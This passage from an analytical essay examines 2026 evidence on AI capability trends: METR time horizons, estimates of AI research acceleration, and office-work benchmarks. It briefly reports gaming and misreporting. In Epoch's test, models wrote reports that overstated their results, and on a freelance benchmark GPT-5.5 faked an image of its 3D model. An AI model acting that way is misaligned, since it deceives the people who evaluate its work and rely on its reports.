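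In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found another reason to be careful with the slope. He dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. In the data, tasks that take people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

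Models crossed that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration then may be an artefact. The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon 12 times as long, which means the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. METR's private tasks alone give a lower estimate of seven hours for Opus 4.6, but that still implies a doubling time of only a little over four months.

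*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November. Faisal gives METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year.

### Why the suite stopped separating the best models

METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, so it needs tasks that the model usually fails. By February 2026 it had few such tasks left. Its suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon. People had been timed successfully on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long software engineering tasks at least some of the time. These results can rule out a short horizon, but they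 can't show whether the horizon is very long.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

With so few hard tasks, small decisions about the analysis make a large difference. In March, METR (2026) tested how several such decisions affected Opus 4.6's horizon. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced it from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

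In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

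The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four, so the tasks that look longest probably include many overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

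The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR ignores testers who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look shorter than they should and the doubling time would also be wrong, but this has not been tested.

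### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Progress in 2026 quickly overtook even forecasters who follow these numbers closely, such as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance each to less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

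Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too low. Although she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The November result of about a working week is well above her January median and close to the top of the range she had given, but well below 100 hours. The comparison with her March guess is rough because that guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. The new suite contains more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If open-ended tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, they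 would lower the measured horizon.

### Tasks that an agent can check for itself

Cotra mentioned agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer. Those projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the 12-hour horizon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to explain the difference in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

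He estimated that the 50% horizon was around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times as long, for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a program can easily check. He had expected it to be about four times as long. For tasks picked at random from the work of an AI company, he thought the horizon was only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

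This is because the agent can write tests and keep changing its program until more of them pass. It may misunderstand something or make a bad decision, but a failed test exposes the mistake and the agent tries again. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the model does the work. Greenblatt argues that an agent good enough at noticing and repairing its errors has no natural limit on the length of its tasks, so each doubling of that length should eventually be easier than the last.

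He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop too early or work on the wrong things, but continued testing kept those errors from ruining the projects.

Greenblatt also asked the agents to improve something that experts had already optimised, a hard AI research task whose results were easy to check. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding and choosing ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

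These are one person's trials, and the factor of 20 is a judgement rather than a measurement. If a model has a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, Greenblatt's ratios imply a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked software and four to six hours on ordinary company tasks. Those horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings, which is about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

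### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon must grow 167-fold to reach it:

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, this takes about 2.5 years, and at seven months it takes 4.3. Counted from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, those periods end in mid-2028 and mid-2030. Other starting points for the same model give different dates.

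| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (upper end of the interval) | 4.9 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 5.3 hours (lower end of the interval) | 8.6 | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 hours (80% reliability) | 10.7 | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |

An interval that covers a twelvefold range moves the date by only one or two years, because exponential growth makes up such differences quickly. The doubling time matters more. Starting instead from 40 hours in November 2026 and using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months again gives mid-2028. The horizon would take until 2045 to reach a working year only if each doubling from now on took more than three years.

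Nobody knows what horizon a whole job requires, so none of these dates is a forecast of full automation. A year of employment usually consists of many shorter tasks. An office manager may have hardly any single task that lasts more than a day or two, so if length were the only obstacle, models would have been ready for most of that job in early 2026. They were not, so there must be another obstacle, and it might still remain if models reached a horizon of 2,000 hours on software.

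The horizon required for a large project could be much shorter than the project itself. Cotra points out that a person debugging one failing test must keep everything in mind at once, whereas companies routinely divide a month's work among several people. She suggests that most big software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents acting as managers and others keeping careful records.

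She doubts that this would work completely. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written records do not capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers without that understanding could finish might take two months. If so, the important threshold for such a project is nearer 320 hours than 80 or 1,000. Going from 40 hours to 320 takes three doublings, or about a year at the current rate.

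### Objections and METR's replies

The most common objection is that the tasks are too clean. METR chooses problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR agrees, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. It reports that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In November it added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and AI still fell short of people on these tasks.

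METR defends its trend by pointing to other kinds of task, where it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which would put the work with the shortest horizons more than three years behind at four months per doubling and almost six years behind at seven. Those are long delays, but neither would last until 2045. The calculation also assumes that the shortest horizons are growing at the same rate as the longest, which is hardest to check for work that is difficult to score.

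A second objection is that METR's testers were new to each project, while an employee usually knows the code, the customers and the reasons for past decisions. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for such an employee, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new recruit or a freelancer. If someone familiar with the project needed only a tenth of the time, as Wiblin thought possible in some cases, then a 40-hour horizon would represent four hours of that person's work. Reaching 40 hours of that person's work would take a little over three more doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate. But the trend should not change much, because METR compares old and new models with the same testers.

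Models and testers both start METR's tasks without prior context, so the comparison between them is fair on those tasks. But employees gain knowledge over months, which is an important part of their jobs, and METR does not test whether a model can do the same. Barnett considered memory the main gap in 2025, and longer horizons on tasks that start without context are only indirect evidence that this gap is closing.

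Reliability is the third difficulty, since few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. METR reports the 80% horizon for this reason. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at similar rates too.

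Even if that is right, the delay could be long. On the curve for Opus 4.6, with a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon of 12 hours divided by about 2,100, or 20 seconds. It trails the 50% horizon by 11 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at four months per doubling and 6.4 years at seven. The figure is only illustrative, because METR's curve fits badly at very short lengths. Not every job needs 99%. A company can run an agent several times and keep the version that works when the results are easy to check, but not when a mistake is expensive or goes unnoticed for months.

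If the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work stays the same, all these corrections delay the extrapolation by a fixed number of doublings. Suppose the horizon is ten times too long because testers lacked context, a further ten times too long because employers want 80% reliability, and three times too long because company tasks are messier. Correcting for all three shortens the horizon 300-fold, which takes 8.2 doublings, or 2.7 to 4.8 years, to recover.

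If the gap is widening, the delay has no such limit. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is widening. He compared the horizons that METR's trend implies with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Greenblatt, writing in the spring, had estimated that the gap for company tasks was a factor of two or three, and he did not think it was growing rapidly.

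Part of this disagreement arises because Greenblatt was discussing horizons at 50% reliability. Naam also inferred the METR side of the comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so any error in that conversion would affect the ratio. Four months is a short time to establish a growth rate, and the companies' tasks are still research and engineering. But a persistent difference in growth rates would support a date in the 2040s much better than any of the fixed corrections. If horizons on ordinary office work doubled every two years, even a fivefold shortfall would take nearly five years to close, and a thousandfold one would take 20.

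## Has automated coding sped up AI research?

AI that is still poor at most office jobs could lead to full automation within a few years if it became good enough at AI research. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes this sequence, whereas Erdil thinks AI must spread through much of the economy before it can greatly speed up its own development. This is the main dispute between the two camps, and the leading AI companies published figures in 2026 that bear on it.

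### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Some of those figures measure the share of code that AI writes, others measure each researcher's output, and a few measure how fast models improve. AI can write a large share of the code even when models improve slowly.

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI does 80% of that work. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60, so the researcher gets 1.67 times as much done. If checking the AI's code takes 20 hours, the project takes 80 hours, and the researcher gets only 1.25 times as much done.

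Researchers must also wait for chips to run their experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula from Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra chips, a researcher who gets 1.67 times as much done speeds up research by a factor of 1.3.

People also write more code when it takes less effort. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, if coding took a share *β* of researchers' time and their code output rose by a factor *M*, their total output would rise by a factor of *M*^*β*. If *β* is one half, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the total output.

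| Assumption (coding used to take half of a researcher's time) | Researcher's output | Pace of research, with no extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of the same code, and checking takes back half the time saved | 1.25× | 1.1× |
| AI writes 80% of the same code, and nobody needs to check it | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| Eight times as much code, but AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1× | 1.5× |
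| Eight times as much code, all as useful as before | 2.8× | 1.8× |

The 1.83 figure comes from a small METR trial in early 2025, and Kwa calls it sketchy. He thinks the true gain in researchers' output was probably about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

His calculation does provide evidence against one kind of bottleneck. If the rest of a researcher's job strictly limited how much code was useful, code output could have doubled at most, because freeing all the coding time would only double the time for everything else. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that more code can partly substitute for limited thinking time. But this holds only if researchers write code because it helps their research. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate plenty of code that they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that shows the dependencies between a project's tasks.

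### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code output rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 of its research staff to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much.

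That answer is probably too high. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain would more than double the pace of research, yet in its April document on the model, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt estimated the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Developers have misjudged this before. In METR's early trial, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR trial probably underestimated the gain, because it missed many of the tasks on which developers expected the most help, as METR (2026) acknowledged.

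Anthropic separately tested whether AI is learning to direct research, which productivity surveys cannot show. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

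Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, which favours the model. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every research decision resembled one set or the other, Claude would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence than either percentage alone, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

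Claude is much stronger when people have set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another project, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, which fits Erdil's argument that many software innovations depend on scale, though this is a single case.

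In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, so the 46% does not apply to research as a whole. If researchers delegated harder work as the agents improved, the doubling since March would understate the progress. OpenAI had also reported in September that agents did 3.1 working days of work for each working day of its staff. Most of the agents' work was coding, evaluation and troubleshooting, with little high-level planning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. That ratio measures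 how much work OpenAI delegates, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers the company could do without.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was more optimistic in an interview that The News International reported in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it included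 measurements, unless something changed in the weeks between them.

Google DeepMind's experience shows that a large share of AI-written code does not guarantee faster research, even at a company with some of the best models and many chips.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure the last of these quantities, the pace of progress, from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the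 true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

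When Anthropic's recent internal models are included, it is hard to defend the view that Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for this view from public models alone. Epoch AI's public index, which followed a straight line to June 2026, is consistent with it.

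METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed to the first part, in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues translate METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to test Erdil's argument. METR took no payment, and it reported that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work. METR's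 judgement deserves respect, but the public case rests on one index that METR says is increasingly saturated.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible in an unpublished version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Greenblatt, who had no stake in Anthropic's figures, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

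### Can agents come up with the ideas?

Even at twice the old pace, Anthropic's research still needed people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Two outside tests reached a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

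Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done that earlier work rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, but the failures were in deciding what to try and which results to trust, where Anthropic's researchers say people keep their advantage. These failures support Erdil's view that research involves much more than writing code. They are also consistent with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace if people supply the ideas and agents test them far faster.

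Anthropic argues that this may be enough, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. If people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research labour can become at most ten times as productive, however fast the agents are. At 20%, the limit is five times. A much larger acceleration therefore requires AI to take over the judgement as well, and Epoch AI and Kirgis tested whether it can.

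### Do chips limit the acceleration?

Erdil's argument about chips concerns a limit that would remain even if AI had excellent judgement. Testing it starts with separating software from hardware. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which let a company do more with each chip. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms and *g* is the factor by which overall progress speeds up, algorithmic progress must run 1 + (*g* − 1)/*s* times as fast as before.

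| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithms if they supply half of normal progress | Pace if they supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end of METR's range) | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 1.4× (METR's figure for all developers) | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 2× (METR's central estimate) | 3× | 2.5× |
| 3× (high end of METR's range) | 5× | 4× |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by about 2.5 to 3 times. She assumes that labour and chips matter equally for finding better algorithms, which means the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

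Her calculation assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing chips. Erdil's argument is that it can't, which means an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, below 1. If labour and chips start out equally important and the number of chips stays fixed, making researchers *L* times as fast speeds up research by

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Cotra's assumption corresponds to *σ* = 1, which makes the formula √*L*. The 2014 estimate for US manufacturing was 0.7. A value of 0.4 would mean that researchers can do very little without more chips.

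| Researchers' speed-up | Pace of research at *σ* = 1 | At *σ* = 0.7 | At *σ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5× | 1.6× |

If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused most of the acceleration, algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. No number of extra researchers could produce that speedup if *σ* were 0.4. METR's result is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of chips for experiments, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips than usual. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

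The result is consistent with the milder shortage that the manufacturing figure implies. At *σ* = 0.7, research could run 2.5 to 3 times as fast if researchers became about 12 to 26 times as fast. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports cited by Cotra, put their speed-up at about 12 times. With *σ* at 0.7, the acceleration looks much the same as it would at *σ* = 1 until it is well under way, then levels off.

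But a tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. It would mean that each piece of research takes a tenth of the staff time it used to, including the thinking, reading and reviewing. Agents that finish fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks do not seem close to saving that much time, although Anthropic's internal models may be better. Anthropic's staff may be overestimating their speed, as the developers in METR's study did. If so, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or progress on the benchmarks has been faster than progress in the underlying research.

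People who expect a rapid acceleration also reply to Erdil that agents can get more work out of the chips a company already has. In an extreme example, Mythos Preview sped up a training program 52-fold, though Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world gain, because the result depends on how slow the starting program was. But agents also use chips, some of which could have run experiments instead. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

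The other reply is that nobody expects the number of chips to stay fixed. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. He calculates that if it grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would advance about five times as quickly. But companies were already adding chips and staff before AI helped much, and Cotra explains that they needed this growth to keep progress steady as new ideas became harder to find. So only part of Kwa's fivefold increase would be an acceleration over the old trend.

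*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A shortage of data, which Erdil also expected, is even harder to assess. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a shortage would be least likely to appear because developers can produce practice problems and score the answers automatically.

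### How far is this from Erdil's tenfold acceleration?

Erdil gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast within a decade, with no more than twice the computing power. METR's figure of 2 covers hardware and algorithms together, so it can't be compared directly with that tenfold acceleration. By the conversion above, a tenfold acceleration in algorithms would make overall progress 5.5 to 7 times as fast, which is above the high end of METR's range, 3.

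His scenario has therefore not happened. METR's estimate makes it more likely than it seemed in April 2025, but does not show that it will happen. Less than two years into his decade, Anthropic may have gone from no clear acceleration to improving its algorithms two or three times as fast, probably mainly because of AI. Erdil expected experiments to hold research back, but so far they have not prevented the pace of improvement from doubling at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's index has stayed steady, so the same may not be true across the industry.

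The chance should now be higher than 10%, but how much higher depends mostly on *σ*, and METR's public figures are not enough to determine it. At *σ* = 1, fifty times faster researchers with twice the chips would produce a tenfold acceleration. At 0.7, twice the chips would barely produce that even with unlimited researchers. It would be evidence against 0.7 if Anthropic's overall pace rose beyond three or four times its old rate without a jump in computing power. Algorithms would then be improving more than five times as fast, which at *σ* = 0.7 no number of researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

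## Has progress in coding carried over to other work?

Full automation of remote work depends on the tasks that AI finds hardest, because people must keep doing whatever it cannot. High average scores can hide this. If a job consists of 20 separate tasks a week and AI has a 95% chance of doing each one properly, it has only a 36% chance of getting through the week without a failure. At 99% per task, the chance is 82%. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them.

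Tasks with the least feedback are likely to be the hardest for AI. Wiblin reports that METR and many others regard the amount of feedback as the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest. A model in training can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and learn from every result. A manager who raises prices sees the effect only after weeks or months, mixed with the effects of other events, and may never find out whether another decision would have been better. Training on code can still help with such work if it teaches general habits, such as checking a plan before acting on it, but how far those habits carry over has to be tested.

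AI companies also have a commercial reason to start with code. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares about 1.7 million US software jobs, which have median pay of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay around $70,000. The total wage bill for software is about nine times as large. Part of AI's lead in coding may therefore come from companies putting more effort into it rather than from coding being easier to automate, and that part could shrink once they turn to other work.

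### Single tasks with complete instructions

The widest survey of AI's performance on ordinary work comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what each occupation involves. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use it without edits.

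In the second quarter of 2024, the best models reached that standard on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they reached it on more than 70%. Short and long tasks improved at a similar pace, as did most kinds of job. Coding had no obvious lead: across all the models, 56% of answers to computing and mathematical tasks were usable, compared with 64% for office and administrative tasks. The computing tasks took people about six times as long on average, which could explain roughly five points of the eight-point gap.

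This suggests that ability has spread well beyond code, but the test left out much of what makes jobs messy. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. Models did not have to use other software or go back and forth with colleagues. The study also excluded tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that AI would save less than 10% of the worker's time.

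If the trend continues, which Mertens and colleagues treat as a fast scenario, models will give usable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years during the study. At that pace, it would take 11 to 14 years to fall from 30% to 1%, reaching 1% between 2036 and 2039. The study's own curve reaches near-perfect results, at the quality of an average worker, by 2035, because on that curve the halving speeds up as failures become rare. All these dates fall before 2045, but they apply to an easy version of office work.

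OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models produce finished documents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and may come with spreadsheets, photographs or design files. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with an expert's without being told which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, the best model reached about 74%.

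Each of those comparisons took more than an hour, so many newer scores come from AI graders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses a panel of leading models as judges. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 1818 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, with the experts' work set at 1000. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means the judges would prefer the expert's work about once in a hundred comparisons. The company now ties the scale to a DeepSeek model instead of to people, so the June score can't be compared with the late-November record on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which was 1866, held by Claude Opus 5.5.

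AI judges probably overrate the newest models. The best evidence for this comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields including 3D design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a success rate of 2.5% for the best agent. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

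The Center also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human evaluators' overall success rate for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. AI-graded scores are therefore decent evidence that models are improving but weak evidence that they have overtaken people.

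The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is also partly due to better tools, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Even so, the model whose work AI judges almost always prefer to experts' work on GDPval fails on 84% of freelance projects. Those projects involve more visual and audio work, and more professional software, than GDPval tasks do. GDPval tasks also provide all the context needed, and they exclude work that requires private software or conversations with other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell.

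Length does not seem to explain the difference. On the freelance projects, models did no worse on work that had taken the professional longer. The MIT study found only a weak effect. A tenfold increase in task length lowered success by about 7 percentage points, a slope a quarter as steep as METR's for technical tasks. So a long time horizon on software is a poor guide to what AI can do in most offices, however quickly the horizon is growing.

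### Whole jobs, simulated and real

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business, trying to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that models were finishing with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Scores are hard to interpret because the best strategy is an odd one, bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only items with very high margins. Some newer models also earn less because their developers have trained them to avoid ruthless tactics.

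AA-Briefcase is closer to office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four projects that each last several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The model must find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Claude Fable 5 did best at launch in June, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models often missed files or handed in nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one that was hard to find in the files.

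Artificial Analysis gives no human score, and few people would meet every requirement either. The 3% score therefore overstates the gap between AI and a competent employee by an unknown amount. The tasks in a project build on each other, but a model starts each one without its earlier work, so the benchmark does not test whether it can learn on the job.

Newer models do better. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, held the top rating on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811, 158 points above Claude Opus 5, released in July. No model released in November had beaten it. The ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't be used to tell whether the 3% has become 5% or 30%.

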